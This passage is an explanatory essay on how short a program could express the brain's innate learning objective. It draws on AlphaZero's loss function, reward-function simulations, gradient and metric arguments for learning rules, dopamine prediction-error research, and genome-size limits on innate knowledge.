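# How compact the objective of human learning could be, and what that would mean for reverse-engineering the brain

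## What is meant by a learning objective and by a short program

A learning objective is the quantity that a learning process pushes up or down. In machine learning, an engineer chooses it. For example, a program that learns to label photographs adjusts itself to make fewer mistakes, so its objective is the number of mistakes. No engineer chose an objective for people or animals, but they don't learn in arbitrary directions. Babies like sweet things, dislike pain, and turn towards faces before they could have learned what faces are good for. Something inborn therefore determines much of what a brain learns to bring about or avoid. One way to measure how complicated it is would be the length of the shortest computer program that could do the same job.

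Guesses about the length of the human learning objective run from a single equation to thousands of lines of code. The length matters for reverse-engineering the brain because researchers might one day find a short program and write it out, whereas an adult's wiring contains detail accumulated over a lifetime. But "objective" and "short" are both ambiguous, so two people can seem to disagree about the brain when they only disagree about what to count.

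### The parts of a learning system

The board game Go is a convenient example because a computer can learn it from a few screens of code. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) starting with only the rules.

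AlphaZero's *architecture*, the layout before any learning, is a neural network made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, or weights. The weights start at random values. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move (p) and a forecast of how the game will end (v). A search procedure uses those outputs to explore possible continuations and produces a second, better set of move probabilities (π). The *data* are games that AlphaZero plays against itself, each with a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

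The *objective* fits on one line:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Training lowers l. The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the result. If the network forecasts 0.8, close to a sure win, and then loses, this term is 3.24. If it had forecast −0.9, the term would be 0.01. The second term shrinks as the network's move probabilities get closer to those from the search. The third penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples (θ stands for all the weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty). *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, gives the same formula for AlphaGo Zero, the preceding program.

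The *learning rule* is gradient descent. It works out which small change to each weight would lower l, then makes those changes. AlphaZero's training repeated this 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions each time. The *trained result* is the final set of weights, a very long list of numbers that lets the program play Go extremely well. After about eight hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken the version of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol.

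DeepMind trained separate networks on Go, chess and shogi, using the same formula and architecture and nearly the same settings. Each network learned to play its own game. So the objective sets what a system learns towards but leaves open most of what it ends up knowing.

In object recognition, too, the learning program is much shorter than a description of what it learns. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. For networks that classify images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compression tends to stall at around 100,000 adjustable numbers. They argue that this is because most of the information comes from the world. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber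 or foil and that clowns carry them, and we wouldn't expect a learning rule to contain such facts.

Objectives come in two main forms, and a single system can have both. A loss function, such as the formula above, scores a learner's output, and learning lowers the score. A reward function, such as AlphaZero's +1 for winning, turns situations into a number that the learner acts to increase over time.

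Neuroscientists have borrowed this breakdown. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a 2026 paper on altered states of consciousness, describes a research programme that varies the objective, architecture, learning rule and training data of artificial networks and tests the results against neural and behavioural data. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, listed similar parts in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He said he suspects the field has neglected the objectives.

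### What evolution selected for, what is innate, and what a person comes to want

AlphaZero's objective is written in its code, but a person's "objective" could mean several things. It could mean what natural selection favoured, which is roughly leaving descendants. It could mean the innate objective, which development supplies before and apart from experience. Or it could mean the goals the person has acquired during life.

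Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, built a small simulation that pulls these apart. A simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the corners change from one life to the next. The animal gains a point of fitness for every time step at which it is not hungry. Water earns no fitness at all, but a thirsty animal cannot eat. Fitness stands in for natural selection here, and the animal never learns from it directly. It learns from a reward, which depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 time steps and recorded how much fitness each one led to. The best was this:

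| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 1.0 for being fed but thirsty looks odd. The animals were so rarely in either of the "not hungry" states that the researchers left them out when they measured the effect of thirst.)

Rewards that simply copied fitness, which measured only eating, did worse. Every reward function that beat the best of them included a penalty for being thirsty while hungry. Each animal also learned a route between its own food and water corners, and so came to want to go, say, north and then east. No reward function could have contained that route, because the corners differed from life to life.

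The use of contraception suggests that reproduction itself is not the innate objective. People who prevent pregnancy but still seek sex and affection are behaving as we would expect if the innate rewards attach to sex and affection. For most of human history, these led to children often enough that selection did not have to produce a more direct reward. The decision to delay having children may come from an acquired goal, such as finishing a degree. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by Marblestone, adds that a reward for survival or reproduction as such would be a poor teacher because it would arrive too late. By the time an animal had learned anything from it, the animal would be dead or would already have failed to mate. There could still be an innate drive that has to do with babies, and plenty of people long for them, but it would be one reward among others and not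 the same thing as reproductive success.

Postage stamps date from 1840, far too recently for selection to have built a drive to collect them, so a stamp collector's goal must be acquired. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, uses the example of wanting to get out of debt in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. He holds that such goals arise from innate drives interacting with what a person has learned. The collector's drives might be curiosity or the wish to impress other collectors, but that is a guess, and the drives could differ between two people with identical albums. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes extends the claim to every human desire, including compassion and justice, saying that all come directly or indirectly from a reward function in which pain counts as bad and eating when hungry counts as good. If so, a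 program for the innate objective needs no line about stamps, just as AlphaZero's formula has no term for any of the twelve most popular human chess openings, all of which AlphaZero came to play.

Confusing the brain's learning objective with evolution's criterion or with acquired goals distorts estimates of its length. Evolution's criterion can be stated in two words, "leave descendants", so mistaking it for the brain's objective makes the objective seem too short. Including acquired goals has the opposite effect, because the list of them is endless.

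### How to measure the length of an objective

The *description length* of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in a stated language and with stated inputs. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity and write it K(x). For an innate objective, the program would have to return the same rewards as the brain's own circuits when given the same inputs. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so in practice any program that works sets only an upper limit on the description length, and someone may later find a shorter one.

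The first catch is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose the shortest program for some objective takes 1,000 bits in Python. A programmer can run it in another language by writing a Python interpreter in that language and putting it in front of the program. If the interpreter is c bits long, the objective takes at most 1,000 + c bits in the new language. The same argument works in reverse, with a different constant, and neither constant depends on what the program describes. People therefore call description length independent of language "up to a constant".

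The constant hardly matters for the weights of a trained network, which are much larger than it is. But an objective might be only one line long, and the constant can be larger than that. One could even invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole human objective, then claim that the objective is one symbol long. The only way to prevent this is to choose an ordinary language beforehand.

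Software libraries raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Lillicrap and Kording have in mind high-level code that calls a library such as PyTorch. Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) trains a small language model and generates text from it in 200 lines of plain Python, with no libraries. Those lines include the code that computes gradients, which a library would normally supply. The tasks are different, so the gap between their 100 lines and his 200 doesn't measure how much code a library saves, but it suggests that a count including that code need not be enormous.

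The second catch does more damage. It concerns what the program gets for free. Take the rule "reward eating when hungry":

```
reward = 1 if eating and hungry else 0
```

That is one line, provided that something else has already worked out whether the animal is eating and whether it is hungry. Suppose instead that the program receives only signals from nerves and the blood:

```
hungry = energy_deficit(blood_sugar, fat_hormone, stomach_stretch)
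eating = swallowing(throat_nerves) and nutritious(taste_nerves, smell_nerves)
reward = 1 if eating and hungry else 0
```

The last line has not changed, but the program must now also define `energy_deficit`, `swallowing` and `nutritious`. A crude version of each might take ten lines. A version that matched a real animal, with its separate responses to salt, fat, bitterness and rot, could run to thousands. The whole reward function for Singh and colleagues' simulated animals is four numbers, because the simulation supplied hunger and thirst directly as inputs. Byrnes's own example of an innate rule begins by supposing that the senses satisfy "thus-and-such heuristics" for healthy food, and those unspecified heuristics would make up nearly all of the rule's length.

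Different reward functions can share detectors. In the interview with Marblestone, Patel remarks that a reward function in Python is "literally a line", so a thousand of them would not take up much space. That count leaves out the detectors, and Patel soon raises the difficulty that a spider reflex and love would each have to plug into some innate visual system. They could both plug into the same one, however. In the notation of description length, the total is roughly K(detectors) + K(rewards given the detectors). If the rewards share their detectors, the first term is counted only once and each further reward adds only a little to the second.

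The length of the program depends on which detectors count as given. Byrnes argues that the innate objective cannot use the adult visual cortex's ability to recognise faces. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so before birth nothing determines which of its neurons will later respond to faces, and a genome cannot specify a connection to a neuron whose role is not yet settled. He concludes that innate reactions need their own sensory equipment, and for vision he points to the superior colliculus, a structure in the brainstem. If he is right, "reward looking at faces" is not a single line, because the program has to include its own face detector.

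A face detector that only has to start the learning process may not have to be a good one. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, suggest that a brain area for faces might get its first training from a rule as simple as two dots above a line, and refine itself later. That rule takes a few lines of code, whereas a compressed photograph classifier contains about 100,000 numbers.

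A reasonable way to measure the program's length is to count everything computed from the raw signals that reach the innate circuits, but not the signals themselves, and never to allow learned concepts as inputs. The boundary between signal and computation is still a little blurry, because a taste cell that responds to sugar is already a detector, though one made of protein.

### The range of answers

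Measured this way, the proposals can be roughly ordered by length. The shortest is one equation, about as long as AlphaZero's formula, that would derive all of an animal's learning objectives from a single quantity, such as how badly the animal predicts its own sensory input.

The next case is a list of a few dozen terms, such as hunger, thirst, pain, warmth and company, each with a simple detector. That might take a few hundred lines of code, which one person could read in an afternoon. Marblestone expects something longer. He guesses that evolution built many loss functions for different areas of the brain and different stages of development, which together would amount to "a lot of Python code", perhaps thousands of lines. The list of a few dozen terms could also reach that length if its detectors turned out to be elaborate.

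The last possibility is that specifying the objective would require describing the whole brain. What a particular brain finds rewarding might depend so heavily on what it has already learned that nobody could write the objective down separately. Lillicrap and Kording allow that the brain as a whole may have no compact description, but they conjecture that its rules for development and learning are far easier to understand than the wiring those rules produce.

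## Whether the brain has an objective at all

All of these estimates assume that brains optimise something, which Marblestone and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis. They propose that the neurons in a brain area can change their properties, such as the strengths of their synapses (the connections between neurons), and so get better at whatever task an objective defines.

The hypothesis that the brain optimises something could hardly be false if read loosely. A physicist can describe the flight of a thrown ball as the path that minimises a quantity called the action, and a biologist can describe evolution as maximising fitness. Marblestone and colleagues mention both cases but make a narrower claim. They say that the brain has machinery for *credit assignment*, which means working out how each of a vast number of synapses should change to improve the overall result. They also say that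 it has mechanisms for specifying which objective its networks work on, and that evolution has shaped these mechanisms to suit the animal's needs. Nobody can adjust a ball to minimise something else, whereas the same AlphaZero program would learn to lose if its rewards for winning and losing were swapped.

The crudest form of credit assignment, "twiddling", changes one synapse slightly, checks whether performance improved, then keeps or reverses the change. This requires a separate check for every synapse, so Marblestone and colleagues expect the brain to have something faster, probably including an approximation to gradient descent. They don't claim that the whole brain works this way, and genes may fix some circuits almost completely.

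The evidence that the brain has an objective is mostly indirect. People tend to move in ways that save energy and limit the risk of injury, as an optimiser would. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, researchers trained artificial networks by gradient descent to mimic monkeys learning about objects, and the networks predicted how a late stage of the monkeys' visual system changed. The researchers acknowledge that the cortex may reach the same result by some other mechanism.

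### When a learning rule follows a gradient

A learning rule follows the gradient of a function f if it changes each weight in proportion to the downward slope of f along that weight. There is a simple test for whether any such f exists. Take two weights, w₁ and w₂, and call their rates of change u₁ and u₂. If both rates are slopes of the same f, then

∂u₁/∂w₂ = ∂u₂/∂w₁

because both sides equal −∂²f/∂w₁∂w₂. In words, the second weight must affect the first weight's change exactly as much as the first affects the second's. If the two sides differ, the rule is not following the slope of anything.

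A well-known rule for a single model neuron shows how the test works. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, started from Hebb's idea that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. The model neuron's output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's are its inputs, and Hebb's idea makes each weight grow by ηyxᵢ, with η a small step size. Under that rule alone, the weights would grow without limit. Oja therefore rescaled them after every step so that their squares summed to one, as might happen if synapses compete for a limited supply of receptor molecules. For small steps, the rescaling comes to nearly the same thing as subtracting a term:

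Δwᵢ = ηy(xᵢ − ywᵢ)

Averaged over many inputs, this becomes

dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w

where C is a table recording how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. Oja showed that the weights settle on the *first principal component*, the combination of inputs that varies the most. (This needs one combination to vary more than all the others, and a starting point not exactly at right angles to it.)

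Suppose there are two independent inputs, with variances 2 and 1. The first principal component is then just the first input. The averaged rule is:

u₁ = 2w₁ − (2w₁² + w₂²)w₁

u₂ = w₂ − (2w₁² + w₂²)w₂

If the weights start at w = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ is initially 0.384 and u₂ is −0.288, so the first weight grows while the second shrinks. The ratio w₂/w₁ falls by about 63% in each unit of time, and the weights approach (1, 0). The variance of the neuron's output rises from 1.36 toward 2, the maximum for weights of length 1.

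Oja's rule fails the test because ∂u₁/∂w₂, which is −2w₁w₂, differs from ∂u₂/∂w₁, which is −4w₁w₂. It fails even though the neuron looks as if it has an objective.

The failure is easy to repair, however. If we double u₁ and leave u₂ alone, both sides become −4w₁w₂, and there is a function whose downward slopes match:

f = −½(4w₁² + w₂²) + ¼(2w₁² + w₂²)²

Its lowest value is −1, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which is where Oja's rule ends up. Doubling u₁ is the same as multiplying the update by C. *Hessian–Maslov Geometry of Oja–Brockett Flows* (Yoshizawa, 2026) studies the general form of this function, −½wᵀC²w + ¼(wᵀCw)², and versions for many neurons.

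### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Doubling one weight's change is legitimate because there was never a good reason to measure changes in the two weights on the same scale. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, compare the problem to planning the steepest route up a mountain by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is skewed, the same method gives a different route. Both routes go uphill, and each is the steepest on its own map.

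The steepest direction depends on a *metric*, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. With a metric G, gradient descent becomes

dw/dt = −G⁻¹∇f

where ∇f is the list of ordinary slopes. The test above assumed that G treats all weights alike. Oja's rule passes when G is C. Yamada (2026), in *A Frame-Theoretic Criterion for Three-Factor Learning Rules*, uses a related change of metric to turn a version of Oja's rule for many neurons into one that needs only local activity and a single broadcast signal, which a brain could supply more easily.

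We can't tell from biology which metric to use. Surace and colleagues suggest that raising a synapse's chance of releasing its transmitter from 0.9 to 1.0 might take more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6, in which case equal numerical changes would not be equal for the cell. For n weights, a metric can contain n(n + 1)/2 separate functions. That is 500,500 for a thousand synapses, so a theory that doesn't specify the metric predicts very little about how individual synapses will change.

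With this much freedom, nearly any successful learning rule counts as gradient descent. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, proved that if small updates improve some score over a period, one can construct a metric under which they follow the gradient of a suitable loss. Temporary setbacks are allowed, because the loss can be an average over the period. The proof requires only that the update point less than 90 degrees away from the direction of steepest improvement. Richards and Kording (2023), in *The study of plasticity has always been about gradients*, make a similar argument. *Synaptic Weight Distributions Depend on the Geometry of Plasticity* (2023) states that if a brain's synaptic changes are small, they must on average line up at least partly with some gradient, whether or not the brain computes one.

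These results make it easier to say that the brain has an objective, but they also make the claim less informative. "The brain follows a gradient" now means little more than "learning improves something". A one-line loss function is not much of a discovery if reproducing the learning also requires a metric with half a million hand-fitted functions, because the complexity has only moved from the objective to the metric. Oja's rule avoids this problem because its metric is the table of input variances, which comes from the data.

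A single learning rule can also reduce more than one function. *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025) describes one rule as descending one loss under the ordinary metric and a different loss under a metric designed for probabilities. So finding a function that a brain's learning reduces would not prove that it is the only one.

### A rule that descends nothing

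Some rules have no objective under any metric. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, give an example with two weights. A network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should learn to multiply by s overall. Ordinary gradient descent on the squared error gives

u₁ = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and u₂ = w₁(s − w₁w₂)

Ninou and colleagues reverse the sign of u₂. This keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so the weights can only move around a circle. If s is 1 and the weights start at (0.5, 0.5), w₁w₂ never exceeds 0.25, so the error never reaches zero and the weights never stop. They pass through (0.71, 0) and (0.5, −0.5) and eventually return to where they began. No function can decrease all the way around the circle, because it would have to be lower at the end than at the start, which are the same point. Changing the metric doesn't help, because it only changes which downhill direction counts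 as steepest.

The same rule can still learn from a different start. From (0, 2), the weights settle near (0.52, 1.93), whose product is 1.

This matters for brains because synapses don't all change in the same direction in response to the same signals. Most neurons either excite or inhibit all the neurons they connect to, and some synapses weaken where they should strengthen according to Hebb's idea. Ninou and colleagues show that circulating terms appear in a simple network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons with Hebbian learning unless the inhibitory neurons receive no input from outside the network.

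A few reversed synapses may be harmless or even useful. Ninou and colleagues simulated a network with 1,010 weights and found that it learned faster than under gradient descent when they reversed the learning rule for one weight. They think the reversal helps by letting the loss rise briefly, which can move the weights away from places where learning would stall. With too many reversals in the hidden layer of some networks, learning became chaotic. Nobody knows how close real circuits come to that point. So a brain might reduce a loss fairly reliably even though no function describes its learning exactly.

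### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The best physiological evidence that brains have an objective comes from dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release, notably into the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. The theory behind it is temporal-difference learning, in which a learner keeps a forecast V of future reward and corrects it at each moment by

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

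Here r is the reward just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the *reward prediction error*, which is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Set γ to 1 and let each trial correct the light's forecast by half of the error. The errors are then:

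| | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third trial | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave in much the same way. At first, the neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its usual level at about the time the juice was due. A neuron that simply signalled pleasure or the presence of juice would not do this.

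Those recordings did not show whether dopamine causes learning. *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this in rats that already knew one cue predicted sugar. Rats normally learn little about a second cue added to the first, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. When the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats also learned about the second cue.

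Temporal-difference learning fails the gradient test too. If cue A leads to cue B and then to juice, the forecast for B affects the correction to A, but the forecast for A doesn't affect the correction to B. The combined squared error of the two forecasts still falls until both are right, so in this example the rule counts as gradient descent in Shoji and colleagues' broad sense.

The formula also doesn't specify how r is computed. Dopamine neurons could compute δ whether r came from one equation or from thousands of lines of code, so this evidence supports the existence of a reward function, but we can't infer the function's length from it.

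### Challenges to the dopamine theory

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals learn backwards from rewards. Instead of asking what will follow a cue, the animal asks what came before the reward more often than chance would explain. It can then convert the answer into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

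On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. The two theories often predict the same dopamine signals, so the researchers looked for cases where their predictions differ. In one test, they gave inexperienced mice sugar water at random times and measured dopamine release in part of the striatum. If dopamine signalled reward prediction error, the response should have been large from the beginning, when sugar was most surprising, and should not have grown. It grew with experience, as the backward-looking theory predicted. The older theory could still explain this result if the mice first had to learn which sounds and sensations meant that sugar had come, but the researchers thought other tests also favoured their account.

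Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested Jeong and colleagues' model in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after an odour, then gave them extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a different odour announced the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. Jeong and colleagues' model did not predict this difference. A temporal-difference model could, if it also made predictions for the time between trials.

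Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned more from each reward when the rewards were further apart, roughly in proportion to the gap. Over a fixed period, the researchers could remove as many as 19 of every 20 pairings of cue and reward without reducing the total learning. Their backward-looking model explains this, but a simple temporal-difference model with a fixed learning rate does not. The temporal-difference model could be changed so that its learning rate depends on the gap, but that would be an addition to the theory.

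The dispute is mainly about the learning rule. Even in Jeong and colleagues' theory, something has to make sugar worth explaining, unlike the thousands of other things that happen to a mouse. That something would still be part of the innate objective.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) raise a different kind of challenge in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. They trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound, and measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum. The signal there reflected how unexpected the mouse's action was given the sound, not how good the outcome was. By manipulating the signal, they showed that it strengthens whatever pairing of sound and action the mouse repeats. It couldn't teach the mice which action earned a reward, but it worked alongside the reward prediction error to turn choices already learned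 from reward into habits.

So dopamine carries more than one quantity. But an action prediction error still fits the idea of an objective. If h is the predicted strength of an action and a is what the animal did, then the correction a − h is the negative gradient of ½(a − h)² with respect to h. This adds one short line to the program, which can be written without reference to food, pain or any other goal.

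### Whether one number can express every goal

Even if the brain acts to increase a reward, that reward might be too simple to capture everything an animal could aim for. But under the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no matching reward function if the reward can depend only on the present situation and action. This is true whether a task is stated as a set of acceptable ways of behaving, a ranking of ways of behaving, or a ranking of sequences of events.

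For example, suppose an animal visits two feeding sites and can turn left or right at each. We want it to turn the same way at both, and either direction is fine. If always turning left and always turning right both earn the highest possible total reward, then left and right are both best choices at each site. The animal therefore loses no reward by turning left at one and right at the other, which we wanted to rule out. A reward function that can use a memory of the last turn avoids this problem, because it can reward turning the same way again. A brain has plenty of memory, but each remembered fact that the innate reward depends on would lengthen the reward's program.

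*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a goal can be expressed as a reward function with a consistent discount if and only if it meets five conditions. Four are standard in the theory of rational choice. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects, its preferences must not be circular, mixing two prospects with the same third one must not reverse its preference between them, and it must not care infinitely more about one thing than another (continuity). The fifth is that delaying outcomes by a step changes their weight by that discount.

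People don't obviously meet the theorem's conditions. A parent may say that no amount of money would justify any risk to a child's life, which violates continuity. But the same parent may drive the child to the shops to save a few pounds, so their behaviour perhaps doesn't violate it. In any case, a parent's principles are acquired goals, and the innate reward doesn't have to express them. If the brain needs more than one number, the program for the innate objective could return several, as it would have to anyway if different brain areas learn towards different things.

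## How much information the genome could supply

Whatever form the brain's objective takes, children must have it before they can learn from it. This limits its length, by an argument with three premises:

1. Children inherit the innate objective, because by definition it doesn't come from experience.
2. They inherit information mainly through the genome, their complete set of DNA.
3. The genome is small.

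If all three hold, the innate objective can't contain more information than the genome. In the interview with Marblestone, Patel used this reasoning to explain how so little DNA could build an intelligent brain. If evolution's main discoveries were good reward functions, they would fit easily in the genome.

### The size of the genome

DNA is a sequence built from four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits to specify. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) reported the first gapless human sequence, which has 3,054,815,472 letters without the Y chromosome. The Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion letters, or 6.2 billion bits, which is 775 megabytes. (Patel put it at 3 gigabytes, roughly the size of a text file that uses one byte per letter.) People have two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds little information.

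Much of this DNA seems to do nothing useful. To find the part that does, geneticists look for *constrained* letters, which have changed unusually little during evolution because selection removes harmful changes. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) gave their estimate in the title of their paper, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports a higher figure of at least 11.6%, from a comparison of 240 mammal species. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, instead compared the DNA of living people, which can reveal selection too recent to show up between species. They estimate that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the noncoding genome, the part that doesn't code for proteins.

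| What to count | Letters | Size at two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 3.1 billion | 775 MB |
| Constrained across mammals (Ponting) | at least 332 million | 83 MB |
| Constrained (Rands and colleagues) | 253 million | 63 MB |
| Noncoding, with harmful mutations (Di and colleagues) | roughly 210–270 million | 53–68 MB |
| Places where a mutation can change a protein (Di and colleagues) | about 30 million | 7.5 MB |

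Two bits per letter overstates the information wherever either of two letters would work. On the other hand, some geneticists, notably those on the ENCODE project, think that much more of the genome is functional because it is biochemically active. Critics reply that the activity may be noise, as *Genomic indicators of gene function* explains. Even if ENCODE is right, the genome can't supply more than 775 megabytes.

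A program of 3,000 lines, at 40 characters per line, is 120 kilobytes. That is about 1/6,500 of the whole genome, 1/700 of Ponting's constrained part, and 1/60 of the places where a mutation can change a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so each has about 1,500 such places, or about 375 bytes. The program would therefore match the protein-coding parts of about 320 genes in size. This compares only sizes, since a line of Python and a stretch of DNA function very differently.

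### Why the genome can't list the brain's connections

The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing where every connection goes would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 460 terabytes, or 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* estimates only one bit per connection, but the total is still 16,000 times what the genome can hold.

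The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table of their connections would take only 302² = 91,204 bits, and the genome can hold about 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A larger brain has to rely on rules. One of Zador's examples, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", is enough to wire a grid of any size. Another, finding the network that plays Go as well as possible, is an objective. Evolution therefore has to compress whatever it builds into a brain to fit in the genome, which Zador calls the *genomic bottleneck*.

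But Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, so he doesn't think the genome mainly supplies an objective and leaves the rest to learning. For example, deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows typical of their own. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers blocked all neural activity in fish during development. The fish could swim and respond appropriately to what they saw as soon as the activity returned.

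Zador also argues that the genome encodes wiring rules and doesn't directly encode behaviours or principles of optimisation. If he is right, DNA contains instructions for growing circuits that compute the brain's objective, but no formula for the objective itself.

### Compressing a network into a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested how far a working network could be compressed. They used a large network to do the task (the p-network, for phenotype) and a much smaller one to set its connections (the g-network, for genome). Each neuron in the p-network has a label made of ones and zeros. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

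The researchers trained the p-network briefly on its task, then trained the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. They gave the p-network the g-network's imperfect copy as its new starting point, and repeated the cycle. The goal was to make this quantity small:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the p-network's error with the weights that the g-network G generated, before any further training. H is the size of the g-network, and γ sets how much that size matters. In practice, the size was chosen first and the error was then reduced.

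| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network with random weights gets 10% on each task. In the 1,038-fold case, 613 numbers generated a network of 636,010 numbers. For the video game BeamRider, performance before training was nearly perfect even at about 3,500-fold compression. The network controlling a simulated running cheetah was harder to compress. At 4.9-fold compression the cheetah ran well from the start, and it ran somewhat worse with more compression.

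Compression gave the networks a head start but did not make them learn faster, and the benefit didn't always carry over to other tasks. A network with innate knowledge of digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. But when the task changed from photographs to house numbers, the compressed weights were as useful as a full copy, although the g-networks contained 92 times fewer numbers. The compressed cheetah also ran in a conventional way, whereas uncompressed ones often tumbled on their heads or slid on their backs.

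These experiments show that small genomes for such skills exist, but not that evolution would find them. The researchers copied learned weights back into the genome, which animals can't do. The compression also falls far short of 600,000-fold. The method should achieve higher ratios on larger networks, though, because the length of each neuron's label grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

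More importantly for estimating the objective's length, the g-network stored a solution to an objective that the researchers supplied, not the objective itself. So skills can be compact too, and we can't infer from the genome's small size that it mostly contains reward functions.

In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks out of repeated modules and gave them memory tasks, such as working out whether the last *n* digits contained an odd number of ones. The number of trained parameters grew in proportion to the longest sequence when they trained the connections between modules directly, but hardly grew when a g-network generated those connections. So a harder task doesn't necessarily need a longer genome if more copies of the same part can handle it.

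*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets, 2026) used genomes of just 54 numbers to control how a network grew from a single simulated cell. Of 50,000 random genomes, about 95% produced networks that were poor at balancing a pole on a cart, and 1.5% produced networks that were nearly perfect. Letting connections change with activity improved many of the middling networks but couldn't make the poor ones good. This suggests that some of the genome's information has to go into wiring before learning is any use. However, the learning rule was a simple version of Hebb's with no reward signal, so the experiment didn't test whether a good objective could have made up for bad wiring.

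Learning rules may be harder to compress than wiring. In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) made a network's synapses share a limited number of Hebbian rules. The network performed poorly, apparently because finding good rules while also assigning them to synapses is difficult. Palm and colleagues note that other researchers had more success by merging similar rules.

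### What the cell and the womb contribute

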